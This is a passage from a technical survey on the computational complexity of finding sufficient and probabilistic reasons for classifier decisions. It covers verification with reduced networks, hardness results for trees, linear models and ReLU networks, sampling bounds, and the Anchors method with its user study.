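*Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses a smaller network for most of its checks of whether a set of features is sufficient. The method removes groups of hidden units that behave alike and replaces their effect on the next layer with the range of values it could have. The smaller network then outputs a range for each class, which always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above every other class's range, the set is sufficient for the original network too.

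The reverse does not hold, since a check can fail only because the ranges are too wide. For each feature, the method therefore works as follows:

1. Try to remove the feature, using a network with 10 percent of the original units.
2. If the check succeeds, remove the feature.
3. If the check fails, run the original network on the counterexample it produced. If the original network also changes its class, keep the feature.
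4. Otherwise, restore another 10 percent of the units and check again, continuing up to the full network if necessary.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this in their example, using a simplified way of merging units. With only feature 3 fixed, merging all three hidden units gives ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. Merging only the first two units gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. These don't overlap, which proves that {3} is sufficient.

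### Sizes and times

Ignatiev and colleagues' general-purpose solver needed about 53 seconds per MNIST image when free pixels could take any value. Later methods, including *VeriX* and Bassan and Katz's 2023 work, also use deletion, but with programs designed for network verification.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* compares plain deletion with the smaller-network method on handwritten digits (MNIST), photos of objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Two of the networks use sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, instead of ReLUs. The weight counts in the table are calculated from the published layer sizes, and the times and reason sizes are averages per image.

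| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.4 million | 4.2 million | 0.6 million |
| Units | sigmoid | ReLU | sigmoid |
| Pixels | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Largest change to a free pixel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Time, plain deletion | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time, smaller networks | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit in a separate test | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
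| Pixels at the limit, plain deletion | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels at the limit, smaller networks | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Smaller networks reduce the time by 36 to 56 percent, but explaining a single traffic sign still takes almost three hours. The number of weights predicts the time poorly, since the traffic-sign network has far fewer weights than the CIFAR-10 network but takes about nine times as long. When Bassan and colleagues compared three networks of increasing size on the same CIFAR-10 images, the time rose from 335 to 781 to 1,383 seconds. Plain deletion took 472, 1,045 and 1,953 seconds.

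The advantage is smaller for ReLU networks. With a 20-second limit, the method produced reasons for a ReLU network on MNIST that were only 14 percent smaller than those from plain deletion. For the sigmoid network, with a 100-second limit, they were half the size. The different time limits may explain some of this gap. Another likely cause is that many sigmoid units output values very close to 1, which makes them easy to merge.

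The reasons in the last two rows of the table are provably sufficient, but runs that reach the time limit don't show that they are irreducible. Bassan and colleagues prove that a completed run gives an irreducible reason, the same one that plain deletion finds with the same order. Their proof assumes that the check on the full network always gives a definite answer. Exact methods can do this for ReLU networks given enough time, but verifiers often use bounds to save time, and two of the three networks use sigmoid units. So even completed runs may leave removable pixels in the reason.

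The guarantees also cover only very small changes. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. A change of 0.01 is about 2.5 steps. The radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.001, which is less than one step, so that guarantee covers no other image that an ordinary file could store. Bassan and colleagues chose this radius because they found the network was not very robust.

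Allowing slightly larger changes to the image makes the reasons much longer. On MNIST, the average reason grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 153 at 0.01 and 219 at 0.012, and the average time rose from 53 to 110 seconds. At 0.007, the standard deviation was 96 pixels, well above the average, so many images probably had very short reasons. If the network is robust at an image, the smallest reason on the ball is the empty set, however complicated the decision is. A short reason on a small ball can therefore mean that the decision is stable, not that a few pixels determine it.

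The deletion order had a smaller effect. Bassan and colleagues started by trying to remove the pixels to which the network is least sensitive, as *VeriX* does, and got reasons averaging 153 pixels. Going through the pixels in their usual order gave 231, and ordering them by Shapley values gave 176.

Sampling is much faster than verification, but it usually doesn't give robust reasons. Anchors, a sampling method, took 0.1 to 1.2 seconds per image, and the verifier confirmed that its sets were sufficient for 25 percent of the MNIST images, 17 percent of the traffic signs and 3 percent of the CIFAR-10 images. Anchors is designed only to find sets that keep the decision with high probability, so the low rates reflect the difference between the two guarantees rather than a failure at its own task.

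The CIFAR-10 network, with about 4 million weights, is the largest in these tests. In 2026, Refaeli and colleagues explained networks for tabular data with only 13 features. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still too limited for state-of-the-art models, but they expect their method to improve as verifiers do.

### Does a higher cost mean a less interpretable model?

Barceló and colleagues propose calling one kind of model more interpretable than another, for a given question about decisions, if answering the question for that model is in a lower complexity class. The problem of finding smallest sufficient reasons is in P for linear models, NP-complete for trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks. This agrees with the common opinion that networks are the least interpretable of the three.

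The paper doesn't claim that its definition of interpretability is the right one. Most definitions depend on human judgment, and the paper's analysis considers only the worst case. The results also depend on which questions are asked. The paper describes the work as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common opinion, which is a reasonable way to read it.

An explanation that is quick to compute can still be hard to understand. Smallest reasons for the MNIST decision trees took only seconds to compute, but some had more than 40 pixels. A reason for a neural network's decision could take hours to compute but have only three features and be easy for anyone to understand.

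The comparison also measures time relative to model size. Suppose a classifier returns yes if an odd number of its 30 features are 1. Every path in a tree for this classifier must test all 30 features, so the tree has about a billion leaves. A ReLU network can compute the same function with fewer than 100 units. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes time linear in the size of the tree and is coNP-complete for networks in general, but the tree is not more interpretable than this network.

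Barceló and colleagues' result on shallow and deep networks gives little support for ranking networks by depth. It concerns smallest contrastive reasons and only separates networks with 3t + 3 layers from those with 9t + 27, so it does not rank networks closer in depth. For sufficient reasons, the hardness proofs already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so the same complexity classes apply to shallow and deep networks.

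Finding the smallest sufficient set of features for a single decision is easier for linear models than for trees. This ranking can reverse when the question changes, as it does for counting the settings that keep a decision. It also reverses when the set must be sufficient for every input at once. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that finding the smallest such set takes polynomial time for trees and is coNP-complete for linear models.

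## The cost of exact probabilistic reasons

Finding a probabilistic reason involves two tasks. The first is to compute the probability that a set of features keeps the decision, which requires counting settings of the free features instead of looking for a single counterexample. The second is to search through the possible sets, because deletion can miss reasons when the form is not monotone. Counting is easy and searching is hard for decision trees, the reverse is true for linear models, and both are hard for neural networks.

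The table covers yes/no features, a threshold δ below 1, and a uniform distribution, in which all settings of the free features are equally likely. These assumptions also apply below, up to the discussion of other distributions.

| Classifier | Probability for one set | Irreducible reason | Smallest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | not polynomial unless P = NP | NP-complete |
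| Linear model | #P-complete | as hard as counting | as hard as counting |
| ReLU network | #P-complete | at least as hard as counting | NP^PP-complete |

### Computing one probability

Barceló and colleagues call this problem counting completions. It corresponds to another reply the editor could give in their journal example, that the journal accepts only 1 in 20 papers that do not cite it.

For a decision tree, one pass over the leaves is enough:

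1. Discard every leaf whose path requires a fixed feature to have a different value from the one it has in x.
2. For each remaining leaf, count the free features that its path tests. If there are u of them, a random setting reaches the leaf with probability 1/2ᵘ.
3. Add up these probabilities for the leaves with the same class as x.

The sum is correct because every input reaches exactly one leaf. In the three-test tree, with X = Y = Z = 1 and only X fixed, the leaf for Z = 1 and X = 1 has probability 1/2, and the leaf for Z = 0 and Y = 1 has probability 1/4. Both leaves are labelled yes, so {X} keeps the decision with probability 3/4. {Y} also keeps it with probability 3/4, but {Y,Z} does so with probability only 1/2, because when Z = 1 the tree returns the value of X, which is not fixed.

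For a linear model, the same count is a knapsack problem. The problem is to count the selections from a list of weighted items that fit in a knapsack of capacity T, meaning that they weigh at most T in total. This problem is #P-complete. The four-weight model returns yes when the total reaches 6, and the weights add up to 12, so an input gets a yes exactly when the features set to 0 weigh at most 6. The number of yes inputs is therefore the number of ways to pack items of weight 5, 3, 2 and 2 into a knapsack of capacity 6. There are eight: nothing, any single item, or any two of the three lighter items. Any other knapsack problem translates into a linear model in the same way.

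This hardness depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a table of totals solves the problem quickly. We process the free features one at a time and record, for each possible total, how many settings produce it. To check {1} in the four-weight model, we do this for the weights 3, 2 and 2:

| Total of the free features | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
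| Number of settings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Feature 1 contributes 5, so the model falls below 6 only when the other features total 0. {1} therefore keeps the decision in 7 of 8 settings. With 40 features and weights up to 100, the table needs at most 4,001 columns, while there are about 1.1 trillion settings. With 30-digit weights, the table could be as large as the list of settings.

Barceló and colleagues also show that a deterministic algorithm can approximate the count for a linear model to within any relative error ε, in time polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε.

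Neither small weights nor approximation makes counting easy for neural networks. Counting is #P-complete for them because even networks with small weights can represent any Boolean formula. Approximating the count within a fixed factor would solve SAT, since any such approximation of zero is zero and would therefore distinguish an unsatisfiable formula from one with even a single satisfying assignment.

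### Trees: easy to count, hard to search

Arenas and colleagues prove two hardness results for trees, both assuming that P ≠ NP. Finding a smallest reason is hard for every fixed δ above 0, up to and including 1, so accepting δ = 0.95 instead of a strict guarantee doesn't make it easy. Finding an irreducible reason is hard when δ is part of the input, but it may not be hard for a particular δ such as 0.95; the result leaves that open. At δ = 1 it is easy, because deletion works.

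The proof for smallest reasons extends the one for robust reasons. The proof for irreducible reasons needs a different starting point, because the robust version of that problem is easy. It starts from a problem about a formula made of clauses, each of which joins variables or negated variables with "or". Some variables are fixed at given values, and coin flips set the rest. The problem is to decide whether some of the fixed variables can also be set by coin flips without lowering the expected number of true clauses.

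For example, take three variables a, b and c, all fixed at 1, and these nine clauses:

- "a or not b" and "b or not a", and the same two clauses for b and c and for a and c;
- "not a", "not b" and "not c".

With all the variables fixed, the first six clauses are true and the last three are false. Freeing one variable lowers the expected number of true clauses from 6 to 5.5. Freeing two also gives 5.5, but freeing all three brings it back to 6. Testing the variables singly or in pairs therefore doesn't show that all three can be freed without lowering the expected number.

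Arenas and colleagues prove that this question is NP-hard even if no clause has more than two variables. They reduce from clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph has k vertices all joined to one another.

A tree can represent the question by using extra free features to pick one of m clauses at random, then testing the variables in that clause and returning yes if the clause is true. (We can add clauses that are always true until m is a power of two.) The probability of a yes is the expected number of true clauses divided by m, so freeing variables without lowering the expected number is the same as removing features without lowering the probability. If δ equals the probability of a yes with the current set fixed, the set is irreducible exactly when no such removal exists. A further construction turns any fast method for finding irreducible reasons into a fast way to answer this question.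 The threshold δ in this argument depends on the formula, which is probably why the theorem does not cover a fixed δ.

Counting is easy for trees, so one can quickly check whether a guessed set of at most k features is a probabilistic reason. Deciding whether such a set exists is therefore in NP, and a SAT solver can search for one, as it can for robust reasons. Arenas and colleagues write the sum over the leaves as binary arithmetic, then convert it into clauses. The number of clauses grows in proportion to n² times the size of the tree, plus nk, where n is the number of features. The formula for robust reasons has no factor of n². With 784 pixels, n² is about 615,000, so the probabilistic formula can be far larger for the same tree.

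Accepting a reason longer than the smallest one does not make the problem tractable in general, because Kozachinskiy's theorem rules out even rough efficient approximations of the smallest size. But two restrictions on the tree make some of these tasks solvable in polynomial time.

If the split number, which measures how many features subtrees share with the rest of the tree, is at most a constant, a smallest reason can be found in polynomial time, as in the robust case. A smallest reason is also irreducible. The algorithm works from the leaves up. For each node and each number k, it computes the highest probability of keeping the decision below that node that can be achieved by fixing k features.

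No feature appears twice in the three-test tree. The X node and the Y node each give probability 1/2 with nothing fixed and 1 with their own feature fixed. At the root, one fixed feature can be used in two ways. Fixing Z leads to the X node with X still free, which gives 1/2. Fixing X and leaving Z free gives the average of 1 and 1/2, which is 3/4. One feature is enough for δ = 0.7 but not for δ = 0.8. With two features, the probability reaches 1.

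When subtrees share features, the algorithm computes a separate result for every choice of which shared features to fix. A split number of 5 allows up to 32 choices per node, while a split number of 20 allows more than a million.

**Monotone trees.** In these trees, raising a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a yes into a no. Arenas and colleagues show that irreducible reasons then take polynomial time to find. To explain a yes, note that fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the probability of a yes, and fixing a feature at 0 never raises it. Suppose S is a reason and a smaller set T inside it is also a reason:

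- If some feature in S but not in T has the value 0, removing it from S cannot lower the probability.
- If all of those features have the value 1, adding all but one of them to T cannot lower the probability of T.

In both cases, we can remove one feature from S and still have a reason, so deletion cannot stop at a reducible set. It may have to retry features that it kept, because removing a feature with the value 0 can raise the probability and make another removal possible. If we remove all the features with the value 0 first, one pass over the others is enough.

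The argument works for any monotone classifier that allows fast counting. It does not help with smallest reasons, which are NP-hard to find for monotone trees at δ = 1. Arenas and colleagues leave the question open for a fixed δ below 1.

### Linear models: hard to count, easy to search

For a linear model, it is easy to tell which features belong in a small reason. Subercaseaux and colleagues score each feature as the algorithm for smallest contrastive reasons does, with a positive score if its value supports the decision and a negative score if it opposes it. They prove that replacing a fixed feature with a free one that has a higher score never lowers the probability, so fixing the k features with the highest scores gives a probability at least as high as fixing any other k features.

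In the four-weight model, the input (1, 0, 1, 1) gets a yes, and the scores are 5, −3, 2 and 2. Fixing feature 2 gains nothing for a robust reason, but it harms a probabilistic one, because the feature would equal 1 with probability 1/2 if left free. Fixing it alone lowers the probability of a yes from 1/2 to 3/8. Fixing only feature 1 instead raises the probability to 7/8, and fixing features 1 and 3 raises it to 1.

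The probability never falls as we add features in order of score, so a binary search finds the smallest reason. With 1,000 features, this takes about 10 probability computations. Trees have no such shortcut. Even if we could compute every probability instantly, we would still not know which of the many sets of k features to try.

The remaining difficulty is computing the probabilities exactly. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method finds the size of the smallest reason for every linear model, input and δ, unless every counting problem in #P has a polynomial-time method. To prove this, they only need to consider whether the empty set is a reason. They translate a knapsack problem with n items into a linear model, explain the all-ones input, and set δ = m/2ⁿ. The empty set is then a reason exactly when there are at least m ways to pack the knapsack. For the four-weight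 model, there are eight ways, so the empty set is a reason at δ = 8/16 but not at 9/16. We could therefore find the exact count by trying different values of m.

(The published proof sets the model's threshold at T + 1, which does not always give this count. Setting it at the total weight minus T, as in the example above, repairs the proof.)

The same argument applies to irreducible reasons. If the empty set is a reason, it is the only irreducible one, so a method that finds irreducible reasons also answers the counting question.

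This is a weaker obstacle than the one for trees. The proof uses thresholds precise to one part in 2ⁿ, so it doesn't show that δ = 0.95 is hard. It also uses knapsack problems with large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, combining the table of totals with the order of scores gives an exact smallest reason in polynomial time. A user who asks for 95 percent would probably accept 94.9997 percent, as Subercaseaux and colleagues point out, so sampling is a practical alternative.

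### Circuits and networks: guess, then count

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for Boolean circuits, deciding whether a reason with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for every fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1. Boolean circuits are formulas that can reuse intermediate results.

The problem is in NP^PP because one can guess a set and then use the oracle to check its probability. The oracle only compares a probability with 1/2, but the threshold is easy to shift. For example, joining a circuit to a fair coin flip with "or" turns a probability of 1/2 into 3/4, and using "and" instead turns it into 1/4.

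To prove hardness, Wäldchen and colleagues start from E-MAJSAT, which asks whether some variables can be set so that most settings of the rest make a formula true. In the search for a reason, the input already determines the values, and one can only choose which features to fix. They therefore replace each variable a that must be set with two features, u and v. The input has u = 0 and v = 1, so fixing u represents a = 0, and fixing v represents a = 1. If u and v are equal, the new circuit outputs the value of the formula for a = u. If they differ, the output is random, so it is yes in exactly half of these cases, and they don't affect which answer has the majority.

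In the formula "a or r", we choose a and a coin flip decides r. If we fix v at 1, then half of the time u is also 1 and the circuit returns yes. The other half of the time, the coin decides, so the probability of a yes is 3/4. This is above 1/2, as it should be, because a = 1 always makes the formula true. If we fix u at 0 instead, the probability is exactly 1/2, because a = 0 makes the formula true only when r = 1.

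The proof also has to rule out sets that fix r itself. It replaces r with the parity of three new features, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This parity remains a fair coin flip as long as at least one of the three is free. Extra conditions in the circuit ensure that a set of at most k features can't reach the required probability if it includes all three.

When δ = 1, no exceptions are allowed, so the check requires no counting and the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. Allowing exceptions therefore probably makes the search harder for circuits and networks.

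### What a gap in the probability changes

Part of this difficulty comes from sets whose probability is extremely close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore study a version with a gap γ. The answer must be yes if some set of at most k features has probability at least δ, and no if every such set has probability below δ − γ. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

Random sampling can now replace exact counting. The test draws 2 ln 3/γ² random settings of the free features, rounded up, and accepts the set if at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of them leave the decision unchanged. The result is correct with probability at least 2/3. A gap γ of 0.05 requires 879 settings, and a gap of 0.01 requires 21,973. The number of settings depends only on the gap, not on the number of features or the size of the network.

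This lowers the problem's complexity from NP^PP to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of yes/no questions that a randomized polynomial-time method answers correctly at least two thirds of the time. The counting now takes only randomized polynomial time, but one still has to guess the set.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, even with a gap, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a reason within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0, unless P = NP. Always returning all n features already guarantees a factor of n if the smallest reason isn't empty.

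The proof translates SAT into a choice between a short reason and an enormous one. For a formula with 10 variables and δ = 0.9, it works like this:

1. Replace each variable with the "and" of 7 new features. If we fix all 7 at 1, the variable is 1. If we leave them free, it is 0 with probability 127/128.
2. Add a block of 1,000,001 extra features. The circuit returns yes if the formula is true or if every feature in the block is 1.
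3. Explain the all-ones input, which gets a yes because of the block.

If some assignment makes the formula true, we can fix the new features for the variables it sets to 1, at most 70 features in total, and leave everything else free. The other variables are all 0 with probability at least 1 − 10/128, or about 0.92, so the set is a reason. If no assignment works, a yes can only come from the block. A set of a million features leaves at least one feature in the block free, so the probability of a yes is at most 1/2.

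The smallest reason therefore has either at most 70 features or more than a million. A method that always finds a reason within a factor of 10,000 of the smallest size could tell these cases apart and so solve SAT. Computing the probabilities more precisely would not help, since each is either above 0.9 or at most 0.5.

Using linear conditions on a few features, instead of fixed values, does not clearly avoid this cost. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) considers such conditions and shows that each one covers several combinations of values, and that its error is the average of their errors. At least one combination is therefore as reliable as the whole condition, although it might not be the combination in x.

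### From circuits to ReLU networks

A ReLU network can reproduce a circuit's output on every 0/1 input, so fixing any set of features preserves the decision with the same probability in both. The hardness results for circuits thus also apply to ReLU networks. Wäldchen and colleagues note that networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can reproduce circuits in this way, so limiting depth or weight size does not remove the hardness. They conclude that any useful restriction would have to depend on the structure of the training data, which researchers do not yet understand well enough.

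*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan et al.) extends the results to networks with other discrete or continuous features. It proves that finding a smallest probabilistic reason is NP^PP-hard, and that approximating its size within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε > 0. Continuous features don't make the problem easier because a network can make them nearly binary. If a feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, two ReLUs can form a steep ramp that rounds almost every value to 0 or 1, so the feature acts almost like a fair coin flip.

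*Additive Models Explained* (2025) also finds that the type of input affects the complexity class of these questions for additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, but not for networks.

### How the distribution changes the cost

An independent distribution gives each feature its own probability of being 1, independently of the other features. The uniform distribution is a special case, so any task that is hard under it is also hard for methods that must handle every independent distribution. Some tasks that are easy under the uniform distribution are not easy in this more general setting.

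Counting remains easy for trees. At each free feature on a leaf's path, we multiply by the probability of the value the path requires, rather than by 1/2. In the three-test tree, if Z is 1 with probability 0.9 and Y is 1 with probability 0.5, then {X} keeps the decision with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

For linear models, sorting by score can fail. Suppose feature 1 in the four-weight model is 1 with probability 0.9, and the other three are fair coin flips. For the all-ones input, the probability of keeping the same decision is still 0.875 when feature 1 is fixed. It is 0.925 when any one of the others is fixed, because feature 1 will probably be 1. At δ = 0.9, each of the other three features is therefore a reason on its own, but feature 1, which has the highest score, is not.

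Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether smallest reasons, even approximate ones, can be found efficiently for linear models under independent distributions, and how to handle numeric and categorical features. But they prove that deleting features one at a time still finds an irreducible reason if we can compute the probabilities. This works because if no single feature can be removed from a reason, no group can be removed either. The proof is the same as for monotone trees, with positive and negative scores in place of the values 1 and 0.

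If the features depend on each other, counting can become hard even for the simplest tree. Wäldchen and colleagues note that a Bayesian network can imitate a circuit. A distribution described by such a network can therefore include a feature that is the output of a complicated circuit. If a tree tests only this feature, computing the probability that it answers yes is as hard as counting the inputs for which the circuit outputs yes. Arenas and colleagues leave open for which trees the computation remains manageable under such distributions.

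An empirical distribution makes counting easy for every classifier, because the dataset is finite. We take the records that agree with x on the fixed features, run the classifier on each, and count how often the decision stays the same. With 60,000 records, this takes at most 60,000 runs, even for a network.

Finding a smallest reason remains NP-hard at δ = 1. For each record that gets a different class, the reason must contain at least one feature on which that record differs from x, so this is a hitting set problem. If x is in the dataset, deletion still finds an irreducible reason at δ = 1, but it can fail at lower thresholds. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan et al.) proves that finding irreducible reasons for single decisions is NP-hard under empirical distributions for neural networks and tree ensembles. It also rules out approximating the smallest reason within any constant factor.

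Making the counting easier can also make the explanation less useful. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a faulty classifier that recognizes boats by the water around them. If every boat in the data is on water, random completions that keep the boat's pixels fixed also contain water. The classifier still outputs "boat", so the boat appears to be the reason. A uniform distribution doesn't capture this link between boats and water, so the decision stays the same only if the reason includes the water.

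## Probabilistic reasons by sampling

Computing the exact probability that fixing a set of features preserves a decision is infeasible for large linear models and neural networks, but estimating it is easy for any classifier we can run. We draw random values for the other features, run the classifier on each resulting input, and count how often the decision stays the same. This requires only the classifier's outputs, not knowledge of how it is built. Choosing which sets to test is harder.

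### How many samples are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of such an estimate. With M independent samples, the estimate misses the true probability by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2t²M). To keep this failure probability at or below γ, we need

M ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2t²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, t and γ are both 0.05, and 738 samples are enough. This number does not depend on the size of the classifier or the number of features. Reducing the error to at most 0.01 at the same confidence takes 18,445 samples, while raising the confidence to 99.9 percent at the original error bound takes only 1,521.

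These figures apply to one set chosen in advance. A search that keeps the sets with the highest estimates tends to pick sets whose samples happened to make their estimates too high. If we test 1,000 sets with 738 samples each, the inequality allows about 50 of the estimates to miss by more than 0.05, and the set that looks best may be one of them. To make all N estimates reliable at once, we divide γ by N, which changes the logarithm to ln(2N/γ). For 1,000 sets, this takes 2,120 samples per set. About 109,000 samples per set would be enough even for all 2⁷⁸⁴ sets of pixels in an MNIST image, but that is too many sets to test. It takes less computation to search in any way we like, then test the final set on 738 fresh samples that the search didn't use.

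Sampling cannot prove that a set is a robust reason. If the decision stays the same in all 738 samples, we can be 95 percent confident that the exceptions have a total probability below about 0.4 percent. With 700 free yes/no pixels, there could still be more than 10²⁰⁰ exceptions.

### How Anchors searches

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, built a search method on such estimates. An anchor is a rule that is true of the explained input, such as "the review contains the words *not* and *bad*". A rule can also restrict a numeric feature to a range, such as an age between 28 and 37, instead of fixing its exact value. A rule's precision is the probability that a random input satisfying it gets the same class as the explained input, so a rule with precision of at least δ is a probabilistic reason. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.95. A rule's coverage is the probability that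 it applies to a random input, and the search prefers rules with high coverage.

How the method generates random inputs depends on the type of data. For text, it replaces the free words with similar words of the same part of speech. For tables, it keeps the fixed features and samples the rest of the row as a whole. For images, it puts another image behind the fixed regions.

The search builds rules from the bottom up:

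1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition that is true of x, in every possible way. Discard any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far, because further conditions can only lower it.
3. Use sampling to find the 10 extended rules with the highest precision, and keep only those.
4. If any of them reaches δ with enough confidence and has higher coverage than the best anchor so far, record it as the new best.
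5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no extensions remain.

Keeping several candidates in this way is called beam search. A greedy search keeps only one, so it cannot undo a bad choice.

Step 3 could waste many samples on rules that are obviously bad. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this by treating the step as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Here each rule is a machine, and a pull is one run of the classifier on a random input that satisfies the rule. The algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. To find a single best rule, it repeatedly samples from the rule with the highest estimated precision and from whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops once that upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a chosen tolerance.

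For example, on the all-ones input to the four-weight model, with fair coin flips for the free features, fixing feature 1 gives precision 0.875 and fixing any other single feature gives 0.625. After 100 samples each, Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals of about ±0.136, though KL-LUCB uses tighter ones. If the estimates are exactly right, the lower bound for feature 1 is 0.739 and the highest upper bound among the others is 0.761. The difference of 0.022 is within the tolerance of 0.1 that Ribeiro and colleagues use, so the algorithm selects feature 1.

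Step 4 can need more samples than step 3. Showing that feature 1 alone reaches δ = 0.8 requires shrinking the interval to ±0.075, which takes about 330 samples. If δ were exactly 0.875, the interval might never exclude δ, so in practice one has to limit the number of samples.

### What Anchors guarantees

In each round, the search keeps rules whose precision is, with 95 percent confidence, within 0.1 of the best available. The search accepts an anchor only when the samples show with similar confidence that its precision reaches δ. The 5 percent risk applies to each round separately, so over six rounds the risk of at least one error could be as high as 30 percent. Testing the final rule on fresh samples avoids this problem.

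The rule is not guaranteed to be short. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, give a simple example in which the greedy version fails. The classifier has many yes/no features and returns yes when exactly one of two particular features is 1. Those two features are a sufficient reason for every decision. But fixing either one alone leaves the probability at 1/2, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature, so the greedy search has no basis for choosing between them. With 100 features and random choices, it adds about 33 irrelevant features on average before it finds one of the two that matter. Blanc and colleagues note that beam search also fails on similar classifiers. The final set need not be irreducible, since all the irrelevant features in this example could be removed.

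Decisions near the boundary between two classes can also produce long anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model predicts, with probability 0.57, to earn more than $50,000. His anchor contains nine of his twelve attributes, so it applies to very few other people.

Across three tabular datasets, with three kinds of model each, anchors had an average precision of 93 to nearly 100 percent on test data. The average anchor applied to between 1 and 29 percent of the test cases.

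### Do anchors help people predict a model?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They compared anchors with LIME, an earlier method that approximates the model near the input by a weighted sum of features. Two tasks used tabular data, one on income and the other on whether released prisoners reoffend. In the other two tasks, a model answered questions about a picture.

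For the tabular tasks, the students first looked at 10 predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, and later a second. Before and after each round, they predicted the model's output on 10 new cases. For each picture, they predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. Each student used anchors for one task of each type and LIME for the other. Students were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know". The table shows how often they answered, and how often those answers were correct, before any explanation and after the first round.

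| Task | Correct: none | Correct: LIME | Correct: anchor | Answered: none | Answered: LIME | Answered: anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% | 68% | 100% | 80% | 89% | 43% |
| Reoffending | 83% | 98% | 98% | 64% | 55% | 25% |
| Picture 1 | 62% | 58% | 93% | 40% | 72% | 32% |
| Picture 2 | 68% | 76% | 99% | 31% | 54% | 27% |

Students who saw an anchor were almost always right when they answered, and they were faster. On the income task, they took 13 seconds per prediction, compared with 29 for LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

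But they also answered much less often. Multiplying the two percentages gives the approximate share of all cases that the students predicted correctly. On the income task, this was 43 percent with an anchor, 61 percent with LIME and 44 percent with no explanation. The share was also higher with LIME on the other three tasks. So anchors mainly helped the students recognize which cases they could predict, but didn't help them predict more cases than LIME did. That is still valuable when a confident mistake would be harmful. On the income task, the students gave confident wrong answers in 28 percent of all cases with LIME and in none with an anchor.

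A second explanation narrowed the gap in how often students answered, but on the income task their accuracy with anchors fell to 87 percent, slightly below LIME's 90 percent. Only about 13 students used each method on each task, so small differences mean little.

### A flexible threshold for linear models

When a set's true probability is very close to δ, no reasonable number of samples can show whether it is above or below δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore look for a set that is a smallest reason for some threshold δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε. The user chooses this range but not the exact value of δ*.

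For linear models, the algorithm draws δ* at random from this range. It then runs the binary search over features sorted by score, estimating each probability by sampling instead of computing it exactly. It returns the features it finds and δ*.

In the four-weight model, fixing the first 0, 1 and 2 features gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.875 and 1. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, δ* lies between 0.85 and 0.95. The algorithm returns {1} if δ* is at most 0.875, which happens a quarter of the time, and a pair of features otherwise. Sampling is likely to give the wrong result only if δ* is extremely close to 0.875.

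The running time is roughly proportional to n/(ε²γ²), where γ is the allowed failure probability. This is polynomial but slow. Subercaseaux and colleagues report no experiments, but say that handling 500 features with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 already takes a lot of computation. Their formula gives about 300 million samples for each of the roughly nine steps of the binary search.

Most of those samples are unnecessary if the user doesn't need to know δ*. The proof requires estimates precise enough that δ* is unlikely to be too close to any probability the search tests. It adds up the risk over those tests as if δ* had no influence on which sets are tested, although it does. A simpler argument avoids this problem by comparing the estimates with δ itself, and it needs them to be accurate only to within ε. If the search returns the first k features, their true probability is at least δ − ε, and the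 probability for the first k − 1 is below δ + ε. Each added feature strictly raises the probability until it reaches 1. So the first k features reach some threshold in the allowed range that the first k − 1 do not, and the result is a smallest reason for that threshold. In the example with 500 features, this takes about 375 samples per step.

A company that has promised its customers 95 percent can't accept 94 percent, so Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest shifting the range. With a target of 0.96 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is always between 0.95 and 0.97. A customer who cares more about a short reason can set the target to 0.94 instead and get a reason no longer than the smallest one for 0.95.

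However, a small change in the probability threshold can greatly change the length of the shortest reason. Suppose a linear model has one feature with weight 5,000 and 10,000 features with weight 1, and returns yes when the total reaches 10,000. For the all-ones input, fixing the heavy feature alone preserves the decision with probability just above 0.50. Reaching 0.55 requires fixing 12 more features, 13 in total. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that the ratio between two such lengths can grow almost as fast as the square root of n.

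*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* calls this algorithm the main positive result on probabilistic reasons to date. The same relaxation does not help with decision trees, because Kozachinskiy's theorem rules out even rough approximations for them.

### Reasons that are short on average

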